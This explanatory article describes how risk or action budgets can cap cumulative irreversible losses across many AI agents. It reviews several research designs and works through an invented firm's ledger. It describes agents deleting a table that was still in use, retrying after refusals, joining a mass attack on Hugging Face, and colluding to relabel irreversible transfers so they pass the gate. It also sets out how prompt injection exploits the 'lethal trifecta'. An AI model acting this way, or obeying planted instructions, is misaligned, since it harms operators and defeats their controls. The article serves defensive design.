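Asbestos work added 47.1 deaths among non-smokers, and smoking added 111.3 among men who had not worked with asbestos. If the two harms added up, smokers who worked with asbestos would have a rate of 169.7 (the baseline of 11.3 + 47.1 + 111.3). Their actual rate was more than three times that, and close to the 634 expected if the two risks multiplied.

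Later evidence is less uniform. In a 2013 study of insulation workers by Steven Markowitz and colleagues, the size of the synergy between smoking and asbestos depended on whether the worker had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos. The two risks roughly added in workers without asbestosis. Smokers with asbestosis died of lung cancer at about 37 times the rate of non-smokers without asbestos exposure, while adding the separate risks would give about 17 times.

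OSHA forbids smoking in areas where the work exposes people to asbestos, and requires employers to tell workers about the combined risk. It does this instead of adjusting the asbestos limit for smoking. Banning the combination doesn't require a precise estimate of the synergy, and is harder to get around than counting the combined exposure more heavily against a limit.

A well-known case of this in AI agents is the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to material from strangers, and the ability to send information out. A stranger can hide an instruction in a web page or email that makes an agent with all three send him the data. The attack fails if any one of the three is missing. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent no more than two abilities from a similar set in one session unless a person supervises. This kind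 of rule suits AI well because an attacker would seek out the combination it forbids, but it works only for combinations that someone has already identified.

### Losses that strike together

Even when each agent's risk is counted correctly, the total may be a poor guide to how much harm could occur on the worst day. The union bound limits the probability that anything goes wrong, but not how much goes wrong at once.

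Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance today of a failure that costs £10,000. The failures may be independent or fully correlated, in which case either all the agents fail or none does.

| | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Chance of any failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least five failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of at least ten failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
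| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

A ledger of average losses shows £10,000 a day whether the agents are fully correlated or independent. The union bound is also valid in both cases, and is 100% in each. But the company loses £1 million on about one day in a hundred if the agents are fully correlated, whereas it would almost never lose more than £50,000 in a day if they are independent.

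Even a small shared cause makes it much more likely that all the agents fail together. Engineers who assess safety equipment often use a "beta factor", the fraction of failures they expect to disable all the backups at once. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing and the beta factor is 10%, each has a 0.1% chance of failing with all the others and a 0.9% chance of failing independently. The chance that all 100 fail is then about 1 in 1,000.

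AI agents built on the same model share its weaknesses and often have the same instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The union bound remains useful for putting an upper limit on the chance that at least one of several events occurs. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use it to choose which AI agents should carry out the successive steps of a task. Suppose two agents share a risk budget of 10% equally. For each agent, the method finds a level of loss that the agent exceeds only 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one exceeds its level is at most 10%. If the agents are independent, the exact figure is 9.75%, so the bound is only 0.25 percentage points too high. Shabadi and Alur prove that, with independent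 agents and enough samples, their method comes close to the best choice. Their experiments suggest that it also tolerates some correlation.

However, they define the team's loss as the largest loss of any one agent. That makes sense for their drone example, where the loss depends on how close the drone comes to an obstacle at any point on its route. It would be a poor measure for the company with 100 agents, because the largest single loss is £10,000 whether one agent fails or all do.

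Bank regulators limit correlated losses with a separate cap on concentration. International rules generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower at 25% of its core capital, and treat several borrowers as one if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail. An operator could likewise group agents that share a model, a set of instructions or a supplier. If the company could survive a loss of £200,000, it would let no more than 20 agents from one group act at a time before someone checked the results.

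This remedy suits AI better than a beta factor taken from past failures. An attacker who finds a message that misleads one copy can send it to every copy, so agents that have always failed separately may fail together the first time someone attacks them this way. The operator should assume that failures within a group are fully correlated. Dividing the work between different models helps, but they may still share weaknesses.

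### Harms that appear only past a threshold

Some harms do not appear until the cumulative total passes a threshold. A shallow lake can absorb phosphorus for years and stay clear, then turn green with algae within a season or two. Cutting phosphorus to its earlier level may not clear the water. Counting every kilogram equally would overstate the harm of the early discharges and greatly understate the harm of the one that turns the lake green.

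For harms of this kind, regulators set a separate limit some way below the threshold, as the NRC does for radiation injuries to the skin. This works only if they know where the threshold is. ICRP now puts the threshold for cataracts at about 500 mGy, lower than it once thought, and some research suggests there may be no threshold. The NRC is keeping its limit for the lens of the eye at 150 mSv a year, partly because that is less than half the new threshold. But if the threshold applies to dose accumulated over years, as ICRP assumes, a worker at the annual limit would pass it in the fourth year. The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements has recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year, at which a worker would pass the threshold in the eleventh year.

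Privacy has thresholds too. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans could be uniquely identified by their postcode, date of birth and sex, though a later estimate was 63%. Each of these facts alone fits thousands of people. If an agent publishes one of them about an anonymous patient on each of three days, the first two disclosures may do no harm, and the third may reveal who the patient is. A daily budget for disclosures would not prevent this. The operator needs a lasting record of what agents have already disclosed about each patient, and a rule that blocks any fact that would identify the patient when combined with earlier disclosures.

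A limit just below a threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below the limit. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so someone with $27,000 to hide might make three deposits of $9,000. The rules therefore require a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are for the same person on the same day, and make it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. An AI operator can copy the first rule by adding up related actions across agents and accounts and comparing the total with the limit. The ban on splitting deters people because they can go to prison, so an AI version has to apply to the principal, not the agent.

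## AI action budgets proposed and tested so far

Researchers were already capping harm that builds up over many actions before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers who also want to limit damage can use a constrained Markov decision process. This gives each step a cost as well as a reward, such as one unit whenever a robot hits something, and limits the expected total cost:

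maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs and d is the limit.

A limit on average loss does little to prevent a large loss in a single run. Suppose an agent does no damage in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and loses £1 million in the other. Its average loss is £100 per run, which meets a limit of £200, but that limit would not interrupt the disastrous run. An action budget applies to each run while it is under way. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) uses both kinds of limit. Its planning stage caps the expected charge across many runs, and a ledger then caps the charge in each one.

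Pan and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a budget counts the worst sampled outcomes of a step or a plain average. If the worst outcomes don't fit the remaining budget, their system undoes the step and tries up to three alternatives before ending the task with a safe reply. With this system, 44% of the attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded. The share rose to 70% when the researchers used a plain average instead, and to 88% when they removed the budget, the same as with no defence. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

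Averaging over targets can hide failures too. In one experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a filter had to keep violations below 10% across all the fields in an agent's tool calls. It kept them to 2.9%, but it let through every field that the attackers had targeted. A separate limit for each field blocked all of those fields.

### How the irreversibility budget works

The fullest design for a group of agents comes from Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. They propose treating irreversible loss the way an operating system treats a computer's memory, which it divides among programs, refusing any request that exceeds what is left.

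Each action uses an amount of the budget equal to its residual loss at a 95% level, which the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation, a company that backs out of an order recovers 75% of the order's value on average, and its loss is no more than 52% of that value in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, about twice its average loss of $3,750.

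Each charge counts against three balances, one each for the agent, its workflow (the job that several agents share) and its tenant (the company that owns the agents). An action goes through four steps.

1. The agent proposes the action. A trusted registry classifies it from the tool and the request, so the agent cannot describe a final payment as refundable.
2. A pricing service that the agent does not control calculates the charge.
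3. The ledger checks all three balances together. If the charge fits, the ledger reserves it in all three, so two agents cannot spend the same allowance. Otherwise it refuses the action.
4. The ledger confirms the charge when the action takes effect, or releases it if the agent cancels.

A person may approve an action beyond the budget, but that action counts against a separate, audited allocation, and the ordinary budget stays the same size.

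### A simulated rush to buy

In the simulation, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day. For a short period, a supplier's price alert makes every agent 100 times more likely to order. The agents would normally place one or two orders in that time, but they propose about 125.

With checks only on individual orders and on how often each agent buys, the group exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. It never exceeded the limit with the budget in place, and the actual loss came to about 48% of the limit. The loss was this low because each dollar ordered uses 52 cents of the budget but loses only 25 cents on average. A budget of $250,000 therefore covers $481,000 of orders, with an average loss of $120,000.

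| Number of agents | Loss as a multiple of the limit, separate checks | With the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The 48-fold figure is less remarkable than it looks because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the company's limit at $250,000 while the number of agents grew. Twenty times as many agents produced 20 times the loss, but a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss than one with 50. The simulation still shows that separate checks cannot detect the problem, however many agents there are.

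Simpler group controls did worse. A circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit allowed losses of 1.03 times the limit when information was instant, and 2.2 times the limit when loss reports were delayed by the length of the rush. Dividing the budget equally would give each agent $5,000, which is less than the charge for a typical order. A cap on the face value of orders is workable, but when some purchases were refundable and others final, charging by residual loss let the agents do 1.8 times as much business as that cap did.

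The budget also blocked 86% of the rush. Ordinary purchases before the alert were unaffected, but later ones had to wait for the budget to refill. When a human authority could approve up to 50 extra actions per period, 93% of the later purchases went ahead, which added $75,000 in approved exposure.

### When the charges were wrong

The ledger never exceeded its limit when its charges were correct. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then made the charges wrong in several ways.

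| Condition | Runs in which real losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges half as large as they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the rush | 59% |
| The same fall, with new charges after a short delay | 39% |

Halving the charges lets the agents place $962,000 of orders with an average loss of $240,000, so ordinary variation takes many runs past $250,000. Doubling the budget has the same arithmetic effect, and 33% of those runs exceeded $250,000. Overcharging is easy to notice because somebody would complain about the blocked business. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed business went through.

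The fall in recovery is an example of correlated loss because the event that makes all the agents buy also makes their orders harder to reverse. Each order then loses three times as much on average as before. The short delay in the table lasts a tenth as long as the rush. When the delay was twice that long, the new charges had no benefit.

There is some evidence that agents act together in this way. The researchers examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public test collections. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. These runs took place in test environments and do not show how often real losses coincide.

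Resets were another weakness. An attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods got 72% of it through, because each new period restored the allowance. Adding a longer-term ledger did not solve this, since it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference, depending on the case.

The design therefore offers a much stronger guarantee about recorded charges than about real losses. Recorded charges stay within the budget as long as the ledger identifies each account holder correctly, all its copies agree on the balance, and no charge is added or removed twice. A guarantee about real losses also requires charges that are high enough and allow for actions going wrong together. The researchers regard this as the main unsolved problem.

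Charging at a 95% level also misses large losses that are less than 5% likely. An action with a 4% chance of losing £1 million, and no other risk, has a charge of zero because it loses nothing 96% of the time. An agent could take a hundred such actions without using any of its budget. Charging the average of the worst 5% of outcomes would instead make the charge £800,000 per action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that measures of this kind have better mathematical properties, and their design could use one.

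All these results come from a preprint, and the researchers chose the order sizes, recovery rates and price alert themselves. They have published the simulator, so others can vary these assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that the budget reduces losses in a real company.

### Charging the difference from a safe default

Chen starts from insurance. Each action has a safe default, a less binding way to serve the same purpose, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The charge is the risk of acting minus the risk of the default, or zero if acting is safer. The contract fixes the default in advance because an operator could otherwise lower the charge by picking a dangerous default.

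Chen's preferred measure of risk gives extra weight to large losses:

risk = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γ × loss)]

A larger γ means more caution. With γ = 1, a 1% chance of losing 10 units has a risk of about 5.4, although the average loss is only 0.1. If the safe default has a risk of 0.4, the charge is 5.

This measure is time-consistent. If one plan will be at least as risky as another tomorrow, whatever happens in between, it is also at least as risky today. Some common measures of extreme loss lack this property, so a gate based on them could accept a plan today and reject it tomorrow whatever happens.

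*Insuring Every Action*, by the same author, builds this into a working gate and proves a limit on losses. Suppose each charge has at most a probability αₛ of being too low, given everything that has happened so far, and these probabilities add up to no more than α. By the union bound, total losses then stay within total charges throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. This condition is demanding, because if an α of 5% is split evenly over 1,000 actions, each charge may have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being too low. By the rule of three, showing that would take 60,000 comparable actions with no charge too low. *Insuring Every Action* leaves a full check of this assumption on new data to later work.

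The tests covered database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The budget needed to release half of the authority the agents requested, weighted by importance, ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for databases. Given this 22-fold difference, a budget that suits one job may be useless for another.

In a small live trial, three AI models worked on two database-cleaning tasks, with five runs per combination. A budget of 500 units prevented the modelled loss in all 30 runs, although in one of them a call to the AI model had failed. The models sometimes kept trying after a refusal, averaging between 1 and 2.4 further charged proposals. A budget of 6,500 was just large enough to cover deleting a table that looked unused but wasn't. The two OpenAI models deleted it in every run, and DeepSeek's model did so in two of five. Because a budget large enough to cover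 a disastrous action will permit it, a separate limit on single actions is still needed.

The gate also had a loophole because it didn't count small payments against the budget. Ten $50 coupons used no units, while a single $500 refund required 675, more than a budget of 500. If the gate adds up the payments before charging the budget, both require 675 units. But if it charges for each coupon as it goes out, seven coupons still fit within the budget. The revised version therefore calculates the charge for the whole set first and blocks all ten. This works only if the gate can identify the coupons as belonging together.

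Chen proves a limit on how much of the budget an agent can use, but does not claim that charging for risk makes the agent safer overall. An agent without a safer alternative may stop working, and avoiding one charged action can lead it to a worse outcome elsewhere.

### Probability budgets for agents that create agents

Some agents create helpers, which may create more helpers. Wang's design, Progressive Risk Vesting, lets them do this freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause a catastrophe. The budget δ is a limit on the probability of catastrophe over the whole task. Before a helper gains the power to do something irreversible, such as deploying code, a governor outside the agents deducts from the budget an upper bound aᵢ on the chance that granting this power will cause a catastrophe. As long as the deductions add up to no more than δ, the chance of any catastrophe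 is at most δ by the union bound, however many helpers there are.

The proof takes the bounds as given, and they must still hold after the parent agent has chosen which helper to use. Suppose half of all helpers are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk is 1%, but if the parent gives authority mainly to helpers with difficult jobs, and those are the dangerous half, the true risk is 2%. A ledger that counted each helper at the average would permit twice the intended risk.

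Deducting from the budget later lets a system try more helpers. With a budget of 5% and a deduction of 1%, a system that deducts for every helper can create only five. Wang's system can create fourteen, compare their work and deduct only for the one it uses. In a simulation of 100,000 tasks, this raised the average value of the result by 5.75%, after subtracting a small penalty for each helper.

A separate calculation shows how quickly authority can spread without a ledger. Suppose each agent with real powers has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and passes its powers to some number of other agents.

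| Average number of agents to which each passes its powers | Chance of any catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

In the last case, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the total only to 51.1%, because the chain has about a 51% chance of growing forever. Real systems run out of time and computers, so Wang treats the model as a diagnostic, and none of its numbers describe deployed agents.

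The charge does not settle who still holds authority after an agent has changed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) argues that a system must also record which version of an agent holds which powers, cancel the powers of replaced versions, and ensure that restoring an old version does not create new authority. Wang's probability budget could be one entry in that record.

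### A military budget and a framework from other industries

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a simpler budget for military agents. Each tool call has a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as authorising a weapon's release). The commander sets a limit on the sum of these scores, and an agent that reaches it pauses until a person authorises it to continue.

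Sahoo's example has eight surveillance drones with a limit of 5 each and 25 for the group. Without the group limit, the drones could use up to 40 between them. But the scenario is invented, and the lowest balance it gives is 71% of the budget, so the limit never stops an action.

The scores reflect whether an action can be undone, but not how much damage it does. On the scores alone, a drone's budget would cover five weapons releases. The pause also comes only once the total reaches the limit, so a drone at 4.9 could take an action scored 1 and finish at 5.9. Checking the balance before each action, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do, would prevent this. They object that simple addition suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large group, but their own ledger also adds its charges, which is why it failed when recovery fell for everyone at once.

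Sahoo also notes that an enemy may want the agents to stop, which is a problem for any such control. The enemy could use false sensor data to make the agents look unreliable and trigger restrictions without attacking them directly.

*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online framework, tries to combine methods from finance, nuclear safety and economics. It requires shares of the budget that add up to the total, explicit rules for combining risks, rewards for honest reporting, independent checks and generous safety margins. It includes no proof or experiment for AI agents, and it identifies verification as the weakest part.

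It divides the total risk using Euler allocation, a method banks use. If R is the total risk and xᵢ is the size of activity i, that activity's share is xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ, its size multiplied by the rate at which total risk grows with it. Suppose two independent activities have typical losses of 3 and 4, which combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5. Their shares are 3²/5 = 1.8 and 4²/5 = 3.2, which add up to 5. The shares add up to the total only if the risk measure doubles when every activity doubles. The probability of a catastrophe doesn't meet this condition, because doubling every activity cannot raise a 60% chance to 120%.

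The proposals differ in what they count and in whom the operator has to trust to set the charge.

| Proposal | Unit | Who sets the charge | Evidence so far | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Risk score | Fixed rules and a language model | Attack tests on several models | The scores rank danger correctly |
| Mohammadi | Residual loss, usually in money | Pricing service outside the agent | Simulation | Charges allow for shared causes |
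| *Insuring Every Action* and Chen | Extra risk compared with a safe default | Gate, under a fixed contract | Proofs, replayed tasks and a small live trial | Charges are rarely too low |
| Sahoo | Irreversibility score from 0 to 1 | Developers, with checks by the buyer | Invented scenario | Scores can be added |
| Wang | Probability of catastrophe | Governor outside the agents | Proof and synthetic calculations | Bounds hold after selection, and the sandbox works |
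| *Quantified Risk Budgeting* | Not fixed | Not fixed | None | A suitable risk measure exists |

### Limits on running costs

Common software frameworks already let programmers cap the number of steps an agent takes, and AI providers let customers cap their spending. These limits mostly protect the operator from a large bill, and they don't stop an agent from doing serious harm in its first few steps.

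Even spending can be hard to control when agents hand work to each other. Wang cites Sajjad Khan's 2026 catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Khan's remedy uses a programming language in which an agent that passes on its allowance no longer has it, and copying the agent does not copy the allowance. The same technique could protect a risk budget.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, address a different failure, in which an agent spends its whole budget without producing anything usable. Their system never lets a helper's budget be looser than its parent's. As costs rise, it steers the agent towards saving a draft or partial result that someone can continue later. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke its rules, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The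 budget still counts running costs, but an agent close to a harm limit could use the same warning to leave its work in a safe state before it has to stop.

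## Setting up an action budget for a group of AI agents

This example uses an invented firm and invented figures. The firm sells spare parts for machinery and runs 40 AI agents that order stock, pay suppliers, answer customers and update records. Each agent takes 500 consequential actions a day on 250 days a year, so together they take 40 × 500 × 250 = 5 million a year. The directors will accept a 1% chance per year of a serious loss, meaning one above $1 million.

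### How much risk each action may carry

Dividing the 1% equally among 5 million actions allows each action a risk of 2 in a billion. By the rule of three, the firm would need 1.5 billion realistic trials without a failure to support that figure.

Suppose 1% of the actions are irreversible and the firm can reliably undo the rest. Then only 50,000 actions a year can cause a serious loss, and each may carry a risk of up to 2 in 10 million.

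| | Counting all actions | Counting irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Permitted risk per action | 2 in a billion | 2 in 10 million |
| Trials needed without a failure | 1.5 billion | 15 million |
| Testing time at a tenth of a second each | Nearly 5 years | 17 days |
| Time to collect the same evidence in live use | 300 years | 300 years |

The target is 100 times easier to meet because the firm spreads the same 1% over 100 times fewer actions, not because the agents or their gatekeeper have improved. The last row doesn't improve, because irreversible actions also come up 100 times less often in live use. The gain therefore depends on whether the firm can test irreversible actions realistically in a simulation.

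It also depends on how reliably the firm can undo the reversible actions. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 4.95 million reversible actions, or 495 a year, would cause a serious loss if nobody undid it. If the firm fails to undo just one in 1,000 of these in time, it can expect a serious loss about every two years, roughly 50 times the rate the directors accept. To keep this risk to half of the 1%, it could fail to undo only about one in 100,000. That would leave the other half for the irreversible actions, which would then need 30 million trials instead of 15 million.

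The firm is unlikely to be able to run even 15 million realistic trials. If it runs 300,000 without a failure, it can claim a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per irreversible action. The 1% then covers 1,000 such actions a year, or four a day, whereas the agents would otherwise take 200 a day.

The firm can make some of the other 196 reversible by holding outgoing emails for an hour, keeping deleted files for a month, or buying from suppliers who accept returns. If these steps make 120 reversible, one employee who can check 80 decisions a day could review the remaining 76. Reviewers make mistakes too, but the firm can compare their record with the record of the staff who did this work before.

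### Eight orders in ten minutes

The firm records residual losses, such as the fee a supplier keeps when it takes back an order, in a second ledger. This ledger is in dollars and has three limits for all 40 agents together:

- $20,000 for any one action
- $40,000 in any 15 minutes
- $100,000 a day

This ledger can't replace the first calculation, because a 2 in 10 million chance of losing $1 million is an average loss of only 20 cents, which would barely change the total.

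By noon one day, the agents have used $62,000 of the budget, none of it in the last 15 minutes. A supplier then announces a price rise, and eight agents each try to place a large order within ten minutes. The charge for each order is $9,000, the most the firm would expect to lose by cancelling it.

| Time | Proposed charge | 15-minute total if allowed | Day's total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
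| 12:01 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $71,000 | Allow |
| 12:02 | $9,000 | $18,000 | $80,000 | Allow |
| 12:04 | $9,000 | $27,000 | $89,000 | Allow |
| 12:05 | $9,000 | $36,000 | $98,000 | Allow |
| 12:06 to 12:10 | $9,000 from each of four agents | $45,000 | $107,000 | Refuse all four |
| 15:00 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $101,000 | Refuse |

All eight orders are well under the $20,000 ceiling, so a check on single actions would have passed them. The fifth would exceed both the 15-minute limit and the daily limit. If the four refused agents try again at 12:21, their orders will fit within the 15-minute limit but not the daily one. The ledger favours the agents that asked first, whose orders may not be the most useful. A warning at $80,000 would have let a person choose among the remaining orders after the second one.

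Without reservations, eight simultaneous requests would all pass and take the day's total to $134,000. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested the same mistake with computing costs. Agents that shared a balance without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes each agent wait while another updates the balance, they overspent in none of 30.

Cautious reservations tie up allowance that the agents don't end up using. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the amount eventually used. The firm should therefore release the excess as soon as it knows how much an action actually used.

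### Midnight resets and rolling windows

So far, the daily total has reset to zero at midnight. Suppose the agents have used none of the day's budget by 23:00, and then 22 orders, each with the same $9,000 charge, arrive in groups.

| Time | New charges | Total since midnight | Total in the last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:10 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 23:26 | $36,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
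| 23:42 | $27,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| 00:01 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $135,000 |
| 00:17 | $36,000 | $72,000 | $171,000 |
| 00:33 | $27,000 | $99,000 | $198,000 |

If the limit resets at midnight, every order passes, and the agents use nearly twice the daily limit in 83 minutes. If the limit applies to any 24 consecutive hours, the ledger rejects all the orders placed after midnight. Only $1,000 is available until 23:10 the next evening, when the first $36,000 drops out of the count.

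Websites that limit how many requests a visitor can send have the same problem. The documentation for PyCurb, a programming library, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute that lets through 200 in about two milliseconds, 100 just before the count resets and 100 just after. It still describes fixed windows as good enough where an occasional burst is acceptable. Kong's *Rate limiting window types* recommends a sliding window, which factors in the previous period's rate. For money, the firm should record every charge with its time and add up the charges exactly. At 20,000 actions a day, this takes very little storage.

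Another common design is a bucket that refills at a steady rate. A full bucket of $100,000 that refills by $100,000 a day also permits $200,000 in 24 hours, because the agents can empty it at once and then spend the refill as it arrives. To stay within $100,000, the firm could use a bucket of $40,000 that refills by $60,000 a day. Cloudflare rejected a similar design partly because its two settings, the average rate and the burst size, are difficult to tune (*How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*).

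A rolling daily limit still doesn't cap losses over a year. At $100,000 a day, the firm could lose $25 million over 250 days. US rules for airline pilots address this problem with rolling windows of several lengths. Under a correction to those rules on govinfo, the US government's documents site, a pilot may not accept an assignment that would bring the total above 100 flight hours in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) or 1,000 in any 365 days. The Flight Safety Foundation also lists limits of 60 hours in any seven days and 190 in any 28 days for flight duty, which includes more than flying. Four 60-hour weeks would total 240 hours, so the 28-day limit stops a pilot from working the weekly maximum every week.

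If the parts firm can afford to lose only $5 million a year, it should add that as a yearly limit, after checking that ordinary work fits within it. At $15,000 on a normal day, ordinary work uses $3.75 million a year, which leaves room for about 14 days at the full $100,000.

### Who sets the charges and holds the balance

The finance department should set the charges, because the purchasing team can do more business when charges are low. Mohammadi points out that a charge is only as trustworthy as the person who wrote the tool's description and the auditor who checked it. At the parts firm, one employee could write the entry for a new supplier, and another could later compare it with the supplier's refunds.

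The threshold for treating a payment as minor should also not depend on the budget. *Insuring Every Action* keeps it fixed so that large refunds don't count as low-risk just because the budget is large. If the directors double the daily limit to $200,000, the ceiling for one action should stay at $20,000 unless they decide separately to raise it.

One ledger should hold the balance for all 40 agents, on a system the agents cannot change. The agents should not have the firm's payment passwords, or they could bypass the ledger. In *Insuring Every Action*, an agent can only propose an action. The gate then issues a permit for that action alone, with a maximum charge and an expiry date. If the supplier stops accepting returns before the order goes out, the permit becomes invalid and the gate must calculate a new charge.

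Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming a charge took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine. The test kept everything in memory, so a ledger that must survive a power cut would be slower. But for 20,000 actions in an eight-hour day, it would only need to handle less than one action a second. If the agents cannot reach the ledger, they should stop, because otherwise an attacker could remove the limit by disconnecting the ledger.

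Financial regulators already require similar controls for trading programs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which also became part of UK law, requires firms to count every order against their limits as soon as they send it. Both the trader in charge and a risk control team that doesn't report to the trader must monitor the program in real time. Similarly, the parts firm could have both purchasing and finance monitor the ledger.

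### Recording an exception

Suppose the $3,000 request at 15:00 was for an urgent part for a hospital generator. A manager can approve it if it passes the earlier test for exceptions, which is based on who gains, who bears the risk and whether they consent.

The trading rules are a good model for the procedure. Under them, a firm may override a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. The parts firm would then record the reason, the expected loss, both names and, once it is known, the actual loss. Nobody should be able to edit an entry, so a correction needs a new one.

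The firm records the $3,000 in a separate account with its own limit, say $10,000 a month, and leaves the ordinary balance at $98,000. If it deducted the $3,000 from tomorrow's allowance instead, the exception would be a loan, and the directors could no longer see how much risk people had approved beyond the budget. The worst day the directors permit is now $110,000, which is the ordinary $100,000 limit plus the full $10,000 for exceptions.

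### What happens when the budget runs out

An agent that runs out of budget in the middle of a job should have a safe default to follow so that it doesn't have to improvise. In *Insuring Every Action*, the default depends on the type of action the gate blocked.

| Blocked action | What happens instead |
|---|---|
| Change a record | The system works out the change and saves it without applying it |
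| Delete data | The system logs the proposed deletion |
| Make a large payment | The payment waits for a person's approval |
| Commit the firm to an outsider | The agent pauses and a person takes over |

The four refused purchasing agents would save their orders as drafts, but they could still read stock levels and make small purchases from the remaining $2,000. Any agent whose work depends on the drafted orders also needs to stop, or it may promise customers parts that nobody has bought. *Agent Contracts* (2026) likewise recommends stopping downstream agents when an upstream one exceeds its budget.

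Its outside monitor checks the total only after each action. That is reasonable for computing costs but too late to prevent irreversible losses, as with Sahoo's drones.

Some agents will keep trying after they are refused. Trading firms must disable a program after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. The parts firm could disable an agent in the same way after three refused proposals. It also needs someone who can withdraw orders that suppliers haven't yet accepted, and someone to manage the orders they have accepted. The trading rules require both, and they require a firm to be able to shut down its program without disrupting the market.

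Mohammadi warns that a compromised agent could also stop the others by reserving the whole budget. A limit of, say, $25,000 a day for each agent would prevent this.

### When to recalculate

The trading rules require firms to review and test their continuity plans every year, but the parts firm's charges could become wrong much sooner. The firm should recalculate the affected charges as soon as a supplier changes its returns policy, the agents get a new tool, or an action costs more to undo than expected.

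If the firm has run only 30,000 trials on a new version of the agents, the allowance falls from 1,000 irreversible actions a year to 100, and any risk the old version has already used reduces it further.

Running out of budget is a poor reason to raise it. The limit worked as the directors intended on the day of the price rise, even though it blocked four agents. The directors should raise the budget only if they are willing to lose more, or if the records show that the charges are too high.

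### Signs that the budget is failing

Split charges are easiest to find just below the ceiling. If three payments of $9,000 go to one supplier for one machine, they amount to a single charge of $27,000, and the ledger should have blocked it. The firm should add up payments by supplier and purpose, and investigate any sudden rise in charges between $18,000 and $20,000.

Relabelling shows up as a change in the mix of actions. If irreversible actions fall from 200 a day to 100 while the work stays the same, some may have been relabelled as reversible. Each month, employees can randomly pick some actions labelled reversible and try to undo copies of them. If 300 attempts all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so this check can miss rare mislabelling.

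The firm can test for both tricks before it starts. *Insuring Every Action* suggests choosing an action that the gate would refuse and resubmitting it under another name, in smaller pieces or in a different order. If any version goes through or gets a lower charge, the gate has a fault.

Bursts before resets can persist even with a rolling daily limit, because the exception account refills every month. If use were spread evenly over a 30-day month, about 10% would fall in the last three days. If those days regularly account for 40%, managers are probably using up the allowance before it expires.

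Exceptions become routine when the same reason keeps appearing in the log. Sixty requests for urgent parts in three months mean that urgent parts are ordinary business and belong in the main budget. If one manager approved all 60, the directors should also ask whether she had time to consider each one.

Losses above the recorded charges are the most serious sign, because the balance can look healthy while the firm loses far more than it intended. Suppose finance sets each charge at a level that the loss should exceed only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 cancelled orders, about 50 should then cost more than their charge. If the orders are unrelated, the number would usually fall between 36 and 64, so 90 would mean the charges are too low. Even 50 would be worrying if 40 of them came from one afternoon, because the same event probably made many orders harder to cancel.
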